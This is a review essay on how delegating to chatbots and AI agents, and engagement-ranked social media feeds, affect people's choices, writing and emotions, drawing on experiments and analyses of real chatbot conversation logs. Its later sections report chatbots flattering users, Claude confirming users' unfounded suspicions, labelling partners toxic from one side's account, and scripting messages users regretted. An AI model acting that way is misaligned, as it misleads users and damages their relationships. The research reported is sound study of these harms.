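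The label did weaken apologies in this way, and it also made blame weaker evidence that John was cold. In the second study, the label lowered ratings of the sender's warmth for thanks and apologies but not for boasts and blame. So if the woman admitted that a chatbot had helped her, she would probably seem less warm if she were apologising, but perhaps not if she were complaining. A real friend would also have years of other evidence about her, which nobody had about John.

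*Human 2.0?*, a review of this research, concludes that recipients seem to mind the sender outsourcing the effort more than the use of AI itself. That matches the friend's complaint about missing thought. It may also explain why *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* reports almost no loss of trust when players in a game sent each other messages written with AI, since strangers playing for points have little reason to care how long a message took.

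### Following advice

When an AI gives advice, the user still formally makes the decision. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the UK AI Security Institute that measured how often people act on such advice. It included 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Most discussed a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked to it about hobbies.

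Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The rate was only somewhat lower when more was at stake. Over 60% followed advice that another AI program had rated as high-stakes, and 62% of people with the most severe problems followed the advice they received. Giving the chatbot personal information raised the overall rate only from 73.6% to 77.7%.

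The trial shows that people often do what a chatbot has recommended, but not how often they do it because of the recommendation. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, because GPT-4o gives tips even in a chat about gardening. The researchers also relied on people's own reports, and someone who had already meant to ring her sister could truthfully say she had followed advice to ring her.

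The advice had no detectable lasting benefit. Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, perhaps because problems are less fun to talk about, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who act on advice may simply be more willing to change something, or more inclined to report good news.

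Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Harm was rare partly because a program screened every reply. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen something potentially harmful.

### Letting an agent choose

An AI agent goes further and makes the choice itself. *The Basic B*** Effect*, by Sandra Matz and colleagues, tests how this changes what people end up with. The title comes from the journalist Kashmir Hill, who took the "decision holiday" and complained that her AI advisers seemed to want to turn her into a "Basic B".

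The first study used old Facebook data from 1,000 Americans. For each person, the researchers drew up to 50 pairs of pages the person already followed, such as Beyoncé and Grilling Out, and had GPT-4o pick one from each pair. A generic agent was given no information about the person. A personalised agent was given their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a 20-line profile based on their status updates.

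In the second study, 348 people chose 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from lists of 150 each. Two agents based on GPT-5-mini then chose the same number from the same lists. This time the personalised agent worked from a 20-line summary of each person's ChatGPT history.

Matz and colleagues measured distinctiveness by how unpopular the chosen items were. Edith Piaf's page, with 69 followers in their data, counted as more distinctive than Eminem's, with 12,353. They measured topical diversity as the Shannon entropy of the items' categories, such as comedy and drama, divided by its maximum. They also measured psychological diversity, using the personalities of each page's followers in the first study. In the second, they compared the meanings of the items' descriptions, which is a much looser idea of psychology. The table gives each agent's difference from the baseline in standard deviations.

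| Choices and measure | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages, distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Facebook pages, topical diversity | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Facebook pages, psychological diversity | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| Films, books and podcasts, distinctiveness | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Films, books and podcasts, topical diversity | +0.29 | about 0 |
| Films, books and podcasts, psychological diversity | +0.29 | −0.18 |

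The second study has a better baseline than the Facebook study, which compared the agents with a random pick from each pair rather than with people's decisions. People may also favour popular things when they choose for themselves, as they did in the second study, where their choices were less distinctive and less diverse than a random selection from the lists. Some of the narrowing in the Facebook results might therefore have occurred even if people had made the choices themselves.

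The generic agent chose far more mainstream items than people chose for themselves, and its selections were slightly more varied. The personalised agent chose less popular items than people did. Its selections covered as wide a range of topics as people's own, but the items were somewhat more similar to one another.

Personalisation helped with distinctiveness because it gave the agent a reason to recommend something other than the most popular titles. An agent that knows nothing about its user can do little better than recommend what most people like, so it will recommend much the same to everyone. But a profile can also narrow the choices. Suppose a woman watches dramas 60% of the time and comedies 40%, which is about 0.97 bits of entropy. An agent that always picks the genre she is most likely to choose will give her a drama every time. Each pick is the best guess, but the entropy falls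 to zero and she gets none of the comedies she would have watched.

Topical diversity fell when agents chose one item at a time instead of all at once, probably because an agent that sees only the next choice can't balance the whole list. It fell most for agents that worked only from a person's earlier choices in the same category and added each new pick to that record. Their selections were 1.72 standard deviations less diverse than a random selection, compared with 0.36 for people's. Matz and colleagues write that choosing one at a time also made selections less distinctive, but in their figures distinctiveness rose for these agents.

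The popularity of a choice also doesn't fully show how similar users' choices are to each other. If a hundred agents all picked the same obscure podcast, each choice would count as distinctive even though all hundred were identical. None of the measures captures enjoyment either, so a narrower list might still suit someone better.

Variety doesn't matter for some decisions, such as whether doctors should try to restart a patient's heart. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), 15 people trained an AI agent to make that decision for them in five imagined illnesses. Participants agreed with 65 of the agent's 75 decisions (86.7%). Research cited in the paper found that human proxies get patients' wishes wrong in about a third of cases. But these participants had just told the agent what they wanted, while a human proxy may be relying on a conversation from years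 ago.

### When everyone gets the same help

A message can suit its recipient and still be almost the same as everyone else's. Gueorguieva and colleagues broke the comforting replies down into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating feelings and giving advice, and looked for common sequences. In one short pattern, the reply restates the person's situation and validates their feelings, then offers advice or information. This pattern fitted 88–92% of the replies from the first three models and 61% of the human ones.

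A longer template fitted 83–90% of those models' replies and accounted for most of the text in each. It also fitted 60–83% of replies from three newer models. Human replies varied more in what they did. The first three models never claimed to have had a similar experience, which would have been false, but 17% of the paid human writers described one, as did 68% of a separate group of Reddit users. A person can't see the template from a single reply, but she might notice it if all her friends used chatbots to console her.

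*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show how sensible individual decisions could make everyone's writing more alike. In the model, an AI system starts with a default output that matches the average taste. Each user can accept it, spend effort explaining what she wants, or do the work alone.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a user who accepts the default loses one point for every point of distance between it and her own taste. Explaining herself takes 30 points of effort and halves the distance. Writing without the AI takes 70 points of effort and gives her exactly what she wants.

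| Distance of the user's taste from the default | Cheapest option | Distance of her output from the default |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Accept the default | 0 |
| 50 | Accept the default | 0 |
| 64 | Explain | 32 |
| 90 | Write alone | 90 |

The person at 50 loses most of her own voice. Her taste is unusual enough for the default to fit badly, but not enough to make explaining it worth the trouble. Castro and colleagues prove a similar result, that people between the most typical and the most unusual end up furthest from what they wanted.

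The spiral begins when the next AI system learns from these outputs. They include fewer unusual examples, so unusual tastes become harder to explain to the system. If explaining now takes away 40 points, the person at 64 would lose 72 by explaining and only 64 by accepting the default. She therefore accepts it, her output moves to zero, and the following system learns from an even narrower set.

How far homogenisation goes depends on the people with the most unusual tastes. If everyone uses the AI and tastes can only be so unusual, outputs eventually become identical. If there is no such limit, they never become identical in a finite number of rounds, though the differences may keep shrinking. The person at 90 slows the process by writing without the AI, because her work puts variety back into the training data. In the researchers' simulations, this made homogenisation come and go in cycles.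 Making it easier for people to explain their tastes also helps, as does training on more of the most distinctive human work.

The model shows that a spiral could happen even with a well-made AI and rational users, but it doesn't show that one is under way. It assumes that each system estimates people's tastes entirely from the previous round's outputs. Castro and colleagues cite other research in which a related collapse didn't occur when developers added AI-written data to the original human data instead of replacing it.

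### Keeping variety

Some of the sameness in AI-assisted writing comes from using the same prompt for everyone. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), AI-generated plot ideas made individual stories more creative but also more alike. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, point out that all the ideas in that experiment came from one prompt. They created ten AI personas with different backgrounds and tastes, such as Carlos, a comedy fan from the Caribbean, and had each write 30 plots.

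Plots from the original prompt averaged 91 on a similarity scale where 100 means identical, compared with 87 for plots by the same persona and 83 for plots by different personas. People then wrote 97 stories with no AI plot ideas, one idea or up to five. The stories written with AI ideas were no more alike than those written without them.

With so few stories, the researchers had only about a 55% chance of detecting differences of the size they observed. Still, the estimates leaned towards greater variety and were precise enough that an increase in similarity as large as Doshi and Hauser's is unlikely. The personas seem to have kept the stories from becoming more alike, but the evidence that they add variety is weaker.

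Another way to keep variety is to leave the right part of the work to a person. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed stories along a chain in which one contributor planned, another wrote, and others reviewed and revised. They collected 427 stories, including successive drafts, with the help of 333 people. All-AI chains produced more creative but less varied stories than all-human chains.

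Adding one human to an AI chain helped most at the planning stage. The stories became more varied without becoming less creative, and they stayed more varied after the AI rewrote them. Having a human revise the stories at the end also made them more varied, but less creative. The experiment didn't test messages to friends, but if the results carry over, the woman would do better to decide what she wants to say and let a chatbot phrase it than to tidy up a chatbot's draft.

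### Words, choices and feelings

These experiments all measure words, opinions or choices, not how widely a person's feelings vary, so a fall in the entropy of what people write or choose doesn't establish a fall in the entropy of what they feel. Suppose the woman would have sent her friend four warm messages, three irritated ones and three sad ones, an entropy of about 1.57 bits. If a chatbot makes all ten warm, the entropy of her messages falls to zero, but she may be just as irritated and sad as before without her friend knowing.

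*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment more directly about emotion. Participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. This shows that the AI influenced how people read emotion in others, as with the labels in Chen's story about Joyce, but not that it changed what they felt.

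*Playing with the dials of belief* argues that making assistants more soothing in political conversations could mute some communities' anger more than others'. That would change a population's emotions, but the argument is hypothetical.

No trial seems to have tested directly whether delegation narrows the range of people's feelings. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some people an assistant that writes their messages, asking everyone several times a day what they feel, and calculating entropy within and between people. Luettgau and colleagues already have some relevant data from the PANAS, a questionnaire that lists positive and negative emotions, but they combined it with other measures into a single well-being score. They could use the same answers to calculate an emodiversity score for people who discussed problems and people who discussed hobbies, but not for people who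 didn't use a chatbot.

### Dots and Muse

Companies now sell the kind of delegation that these experiments only partly covered. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026), Dots can browse the web without waiting for a request, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. They compete with Meta's agent, Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*).

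In the experiments on suggested replies, people had to tap a suggestion to send it, but an agent with access to an email account can send the friend a message before the woman has seen it. An agent that shops for her over months will also tend to choose one thing at a time using her past purchases, similar to the setup that narrowed choices most in Matz and colleagues' second study. This narrowing hardly matters for toothpaste but might for books, unless she asks for something different or the company designs the agent to vary its picks.

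Requiring the user's approval would restore her chance to refuse, and some of the people who trained an agent to make resuscitation decisions wanted a human to approve them. But approving a decision may not feel much like choosing. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, people in a "Human Confirmation" group were less satisfied with the help they got than people who kept more creative control. The confirmation group's rating of how flexible the process felt fell from 5.10 to 4.31 between the first day and the second, although this fall wasn't clearly different from the changes in the other groups.

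## Field studies of social media feeds

Personal agents like Dots and Muse are only a few months old, but companies have been tuning social media feeds for engagement for more than a decade. Researchers have had time to change or remove people's real feeds and ask them how they felt.

### How a feed ranks posts

When a woman opens a social media app, a ranker collects posts from accounts she follows and often from strangers too. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely she is to like it, reply to it, repost it, linger on it and so on. The ranker multiplies each probability p by a weight w that the company has chosen for that action, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first:

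score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Twitter was the first major platform to publish the formula that ranks its feed, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* explains that in the weights Twitter first published in 2023, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 0.5% chance of replying. The photo scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.135, or about 0.2. Suppose the same user has a 3% chance of liking a stranger's insult to their political party, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 2% chance of replying angrily. The insult scores about 0.57, so it ranks above the photo.

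Twitter, now called X, still works in much the same way. X describes its 2026 ranker as a model based on Grok, its chatbot, that predicts engagement and combines the predictions using weights. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists 15 predicted actions, including blocking or reporting the author, so the formula partly accounts for annoyance. The list doesn't include how the woman will feel afterwards, so engagement and benefit could still differ in the way the formal models describe.

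### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people to see whether their friends' emotions would affect their own. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) describe two experiments in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. In one, Facebook hid some posts containing a positive word, and in the other, some containing a negative word. Each time a person loaded their feed, each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the person. Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random from control groups.

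When Facebook showed people fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. Participants wrote about 177 words each during the week of the experiment, so the fall in positive words amounts to roughly one fewer positive word for every six people.

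It is also unclear how much of this effect was emotional, because people may copy their friends' wording without coming to share their mood. Kramer and colleagues argue that copying alone can't explain why people wrote more positively when Facebook hid negative posts, but hiding those posts left a larger share of positive ones to copy. The effect on how much people wrote is clearer and matters more to a company. People wrote 3.3% fewer words when Facebook hid positive posts and 0.3% fewer when it hid negative ones, which suggests that emotional posts keep people posting.

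The experiment led to a dispute over consent. Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. Cornell University, where two of the three researchers had worked on the study, decided that its rules on human research didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), accepted that a private company had no obligation to follow the federal rules and stood by the decision to publish. But Verma was concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Users who accept a general policy don't learn from it that the company will later hide their friends' good news, so they have no chance to approve or disapprove.

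### What engagement ranking adds

Facebook chose which emotions to hide in that experiment, so the results don't show which emotions a ranking algorithm promotes when it optimises only for engagement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied this on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the first ten posts in the ranked feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Each user rated all these posts in random order. The table gives the average rating for ranked posts minus the average for chronological ones, in standard deviations.

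| Rating | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Ranked political posts also expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's opponents or allies, and made readers feel worse about the other side. Ranking mainly increased anger, but readers also felt slightly more sadness, anxiety and happiness after ranked posts. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because companies test their rankers partly on whether people come back.

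Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the ranked feed than on the chronological one. Users said they slightly preferred the ranked feed's posts overall, but they preferred the political posts in the chronological feed. This suggests that time spent is a poor guide to which political posts people want to see.

Milli and colleagues then sorted the same posts by how much each user had said she wanted them. The top ten were less angry than the ranker's selection and made readers happier. They were also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because they included fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents was about as common as in the ranker's selection. A feed that gives people what they ask for could therefore narrow what they see. However, the researchers had only about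 twenty posts per person to sort, and a platform with millions might find civil posts by opponents that people would be glad to read.

### Experiments that change or remove the feed

The audit recorded how people felt just after reading a single post. Researchers have run longer experiments to test whether these feelings add up to a change in mood or opinion.

Two of these experiments came from a partnership between academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced people's ranked feeds with chronological ones. Princeton's school of public affairs gives the sample sizes (Princeton SPIA, 2023). In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid people to deactivate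 their accounts for six weeks and compared them with people paid to do so for only the first week.

Two other teams experimented on X without the company's help. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rearrange people's feeds as they loaded. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. The extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added extra hostile posts to other people's feeds. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use either X's ranked feed or its chronological one in summer 2023.

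| Experiment | People | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues: ranked feed replaced by chronological | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | Much less time on the platforms; no detectable change in polarisation |
| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer hostile posts | 727 on X | 1 week | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer out of 100 |
| Piccardi and colleagues: more hostile posts | 529 on X | 1 week | Feelings towards the other party 2.5 degrees colder |
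| Gauthier and colleagues: ranking switched on | 1,206 on X | 7 weeks | More engagement; political opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; no detectable change in polarisation or well-being |
| Gauthier and colleagues: ranking switched off | 3,759 on X | 7 weeks | No detectable change in any of these |
| Allcott and colleagues: Facebook deactivated | 19,857 | 5 extra weeks | Emotional state 0.060 standard deviations better |
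| Allcott and colleagues: Instagram deactivated | 15,585 | 5 extra weeks | Emotional state 0.041 standard deviations better |

### Effects on mood

The deactivation experiment was the largest up to then on how leaving a social media platform affects mood. Before and after it, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. On average, the improvement was equivalent to about 4 in 100 people saying they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Leaving Facebook had about a fifth of the effect of the average psychological treatment, such as mindfulness training. The Instagram result is less certain because it missed the researchers' threshold for significance once they adjusted for the many other outcomes in the study.

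Effects on some people can be larger than the average. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved mood by 0.11 standard deviations, although Allcott and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison. They studied only adults, so their averages are weak evidence about the minors at the centre of many lawsuits over addictive design. Fewer than 1% of the people they invited completed the experiment, and those who agree to leave Facebook for $25 a week may care about it less than others.

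The experiment also doesn't compare social media with life offline. According to phone records, people who left Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. Tappin's question about what a chatbot replaces applies here too. Deactivation removes friends' photos, groups and advertisements along with the ranker, so the improvement can't be attributed to engagement ranking alone.

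For their preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues changed only the ranking of posts and asked people about their emotions while they scrolled. They report that people who saw fewer hostile posts were 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale. People who saw more of them were angrier and sadder by similar amounts. Calm and excitement didn't detectably change in either group.

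After the experiment, the researchers asked participants about their emotions on social media over the past week and found no significant differences. They suggest that the effects were short-lived. Alternatively, people may not remember small differences in anger well enough to report them on a five-point scale from "never" to "all the time". In either case, the final survey alone would not have detected the change.

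Removing hostile posts had no detectable effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted things. A company might therefore be able to make its feed less upsetting without losing much engagement, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest drop.

None of these studies measured how widely people's emotions were spread. Researchers could calculate a crude emodiversity score from the answers about happiness, depression and anxiety, but this score can fall as people feel better.

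### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the findings only seem to conflict, because the researchers measured different things. Someone can become more worried about immigration without disliking Democrats more than before, which is roughly what happened to people who switched to X's ranked feed. Someone can also be furious for ten minutes and still describe the month as fairly happy.

Piccardi and colleagues found a change in hostility between parties, but Guess and colleagues didn't. Neither a difference in outcomes nor sample size explains this. The 2020 study could have detected a change of about 0.03 standard deviations, and a shift of two degrees on a scale from 0 to 100 is at least 0.04 standard deviations, because the standard deviation of such a scale can't exceed 50.

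But the two teams changed feeds in very different ways. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one alters everything from baby photos to news, and some of the changes may offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts and cut people's exposure to them by 91%. They also had much more to remove on X, where they had recruited people whose feeds contained at least some politics. Before the experiment, about 11% of everything participants saw was hostile by the researchers' definition, whereas only about 6% of what people viewed on Facebook in 2020 was about politics at all.

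The result from X is imprecise. The benefit of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The researchers compare the average shift to three years of growing hostility between American parties, but they measured the shift the day after a one-week experiment and don't know how long it lasted.

The effect of changing a feed also depends on which feed people used before. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching the ranker on changed people's opinions, but switching it off didn't change them back. The ranked feed showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some of them began following these accounts. Someone who later returns to a chronological feed still sees posts from the accounts she followed in the meantime. This could explain why the 2020 study found no political effect, since it took the ranker away from people who had already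 been using it.

The explanation is plausible but not certain. Only about a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and they had actively chosen it. They were slightly older and better educated than the others, and used X more often. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

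All of these experiments also changed only a few people's feeds. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking influences what people write, because writers learn which posts get attention. Suppose that 5% of posts would be angry if no platform ranked them. Writers who have learned that anger attracts replies raise the share to 10%, and ranking then raises it to 14% of the posts a user sees. If researchers give that user a chronological feed, the share falls to 10%, and they measure the effect of that 4-point drop. If every feed became chronological and writers lost the habit, the share would fall by 9 points, to 5%.

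Small effects in these experiments are therefore compatible with larger effects on society, but aren't evidence of them. Even three months is short compared with ten years of use, so it is also unclear whether the effects would build up over a longer period or fade as people got used to the change.

### From feeds to chatbots

Several lessons from these studies also apply to chatbots. Researchers should ask people whether they wanted the replies they got, as well as counting how often they came back, and ask how they feel both during conversations and weeks later. They should also study new chatbot users. If a year of use has already changed a woman's opinion of her friend, taking the chatbot away for a month may not change it back, and researchers who tested only this could wrongly conclude that the chatbot had no effect.

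Comparisons between heavy and light users can mislead. Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own participants and got estimates that were wrong in unpredictable directions, sometimes showing harm where the experiment showed benefit, or the reverse. The heavier ChatGPT users in the month-long trial ended up lonelier, but these errors are a reason for caution about attributing that to their heavier use.

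Researchers could also adapt the browser extension to study chatbots. With users' consent, it could tone down the flattery in a chatbot's replies before they appeared on the screen, which would allow a field experiment without the company's cooperation.

The effect sizes don't apply to chatbots, because a feed can only show people what someone has already written. Even a ranker that strongly favours anger is unlikely to find a post about the friend who cancelled three dinners. A chatbot can write one for the woman in seconds, using the friend's name and what the woman said last week, and then adjust the next sentence to her response.

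Chatbots may also provoke different emotions than feeds do. Engagement ranking on Twitter amplified anger, much of it between political opponents. People who talked to flattering chatbots in the experiments mostly enjoyed it, so a chatbot tuned for return visits might soothe users more often than anger them. We therefore can't conclude from the evidence about anger on social media that chatbots make people angry, or from the small average effect of leaving Facebook that they are harmless.

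Chatbots are also harder to audit than feeds. Milli and colleagues could compare Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological feed of posts from the people a user follows. A chatbot has no equivalent baseline, because its developer's training has shaped every reply. Researchers have to build their own, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with their neutral chatbot, and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as neutral. And a chatbot's reply usually appears in only one person's private conversation, whereas thousands of people may see the same post.

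## What records of real chatbot conversations show

Outsiders can't see private chatbot conversations, but the companies that run the chatbots usually have records of them. Unlike in experiments, no researcher chose the topic or paid the user to talk, so these records can show how often people talk to chatbots about a quarrel or heartbreak. They show much less about what happens to those people afterwards, because they cover only the conversation itself.

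To protect users' privacy, OpenAI and Anthropic use language models to do most of the reading. The researchers write a question, such as whether the chatbot called the user "honey", and a model, known as an automated classifier, answers it for each conversation. The researchers see only the totals, or summaries that another model has written without identifying anyone, so they generally can't read a surprising case to check whether the classifier labelled it correctly.

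Academics have less data to work with. According to Anthropic, they can use companies' published analyses, which are often designed around the companies' own questions, or public collections of conversations, which lean towards casual use. Anthropic has run a pilot programme in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of its data. Researchers can also ask people to donate their chat logs, which lets them read whole conversations. But donors volunteer, and someone with a dramatic story has more reason to take part than someone who only asked for a recipe.

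All these methods miss most of what users do after a conversation. If the woman with the cancelled dinners sends her friend a message drafted by a chatbot, the record includes the friend's reaction only if the woman comes back and describes it.

### Emotional conversations with ChatGPT and Claude

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used 25 classifiers to analyse more than 3 million conversations, starting in late 2024. Five classifiers checked each conversation for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and dependence. If one of these detected its theme, narrower classifiers looked for particular cues, such as a user expressing affection or the chatbot using a pet name.

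OpenAI concentrated on people who spoke to ChatGPT aloud, because it expected speech to encourage emotional use. In a preliminary set of 398,707 conversations, most emotional cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in spoken conversations as in typed ones. But when OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice produced more of these cues. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose to have it aloud. Other patterns in conversation records could have similar explanations, since users decide how, when and why they talk.

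Emotional cues were rare for most people, even among the heaviest users. Phang and colleagues studied roughly 6,000 people who used mostly English and were among the top 1,000 users of the advanced voice mode on at least one day of the study. For most classifiers, the majority of these people showed the relevant cue in almost none of their conversations, often less than 1%. Cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

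An average would hide this concentration. Suppose 90% of users show a cue in 1% of their conversations and the other 10% show it in half of theirs. If every user has the same number of conversations, the cue appears in 5.9% of conversations overall, which is far from either group's rate, and the smaller group accounts for 85% of the conversations that contain it.

The top tenth of heavy voice users make up far less than a tenth of all ChatGPT users. Phang and colleagues also drew a random sample of voice users, who showed every cue less often than the heavy users did, in some cases less than half as often. Over time, most heavy users' conversations stayed about as emotional or became slightly less so, but a small group's became more emotional. The records can't show why, since someone might confide in ChatGPT more because of how it responds or because her mother is ill.

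A survey gives some reason to trust the classifiers. About 400 heavy or randomly chosen users answered it and had mostly English conversations to analyse. Among them, those who considered ChatGPT a friend expressed affection and sought support in more of their conversations, according to the classifiers. Only a minority of the survey's 4,076 respondents considered ChatGPT a friend.

Anthropic studied emotional conversations with Claude in *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (McCain and colleagues, 2025). It estimated that 2.9% of conversations were "affective", a category that included emotional support, advice and companionship, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). This estimate isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's results, because Anthropic classified conversations by their purpose,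 not by the cues in them. It is also a share of conversations, not people. The same figure could result from every user having one such conversation in 34, or from a few users having almost no other kind.

### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions

We can't tell whether a conversation did the user any good just from knowing that it was emotional. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a single week in December 2025, looking for ones that might lead people astray. Mrinank Sharma, then at Anthropic, had also led the 2023 study of how human raters reward agreement.

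They call the harm they looked for situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values. For example, the woman might wrongly come to believe that her friend lied about having a sick father. She might know the facts but adopt a chatbot's view that forgiving people is weak. Or she might want to forgive her friend but hurriedly send a draft that ends the friendship. Losing a skill doesn't by itself count as disempowerment.

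A transcript rarely shows someone's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these distortions. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls her prescriptions and much of what she knows about her illness, and so could mislead her, but may well not. A user who has Claude script every message to her boyfriend scores high on potential for distorted action even if the scripts express exactly what she means.

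One version of Claude discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, leaving 110,233. A stronger version then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. The rating is severe if the chatbot confirms a delusion, or if a user systematically hands over their moral judgements or many of their decisions.

Sharma and colleagues give the severe rate for beliefs as 0.076% and put all three severe rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. In the table, the more exact figures for beliefs and actions come from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, and the one for value judgements comes from *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, an unofficial summary.

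| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Conversations with moderate or severe potential | Signs that distortion occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 7,200 | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 7,883 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 13,172 | 0.018% |

Beliefs rank first among severe cases, but actions rank first when moderate cases are included. The rates also vary by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software, which made up roughly 40% of the total.

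Claude seldom invented the false beliefs. More often it enthusiastically confirmed what users already suspected, or claimed certainty about something it couldn't know, such as whether a man's choice of emoji meant he was in love. Users typically built on each answer and came back with a larger claim, much like the user in Chandra and colleagues' model. Users also asked for value judgements, with questions such as "am I wrong?" Claude called their partners toxic or narcissistic after hearing only one side, and users rarely argued.

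In a post about the study, Anthropic says that AI's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases. That may be right, but the study doesn't establish it, because the classifiers checked for potential harm, and a conversation with no potential harm could still have been unhelpful.

### Messages that users sent and regretted

In the severe cases involving romance, Claude wrote messages for users to send, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. It supplied the exact wording, the emojis and instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending. Users sent the messages unchanged or nearly so, then returned for more.

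Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred. For actions, a common sign was regret. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages drafted or coached by Claude to romantic interests, relatives and former partners. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me", and some said they should have trusted their own intuition. The messages often led to arguments, rejection or blocking. A model wrote the summary of this group, and the quoted phrases may not be users' exact words.

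The rate of 0.018% amounts to about 270 conversations in the sample. About 720 conversations showed signs of distorted beliefs, and some of the users in them had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements because of those beliefs. Most still held the beliefs, so a search for regret would have missed them. Testing whether people endorse their choices on reflection would miss them for the same reason.

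Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably lower bounds, since they studied each conversation in isolation and many people wouldn't return to tell a chatbot that its message had backfired. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the classifiers seldom find harm where there is none, and the researchers had only a handful of known cases to check them against.

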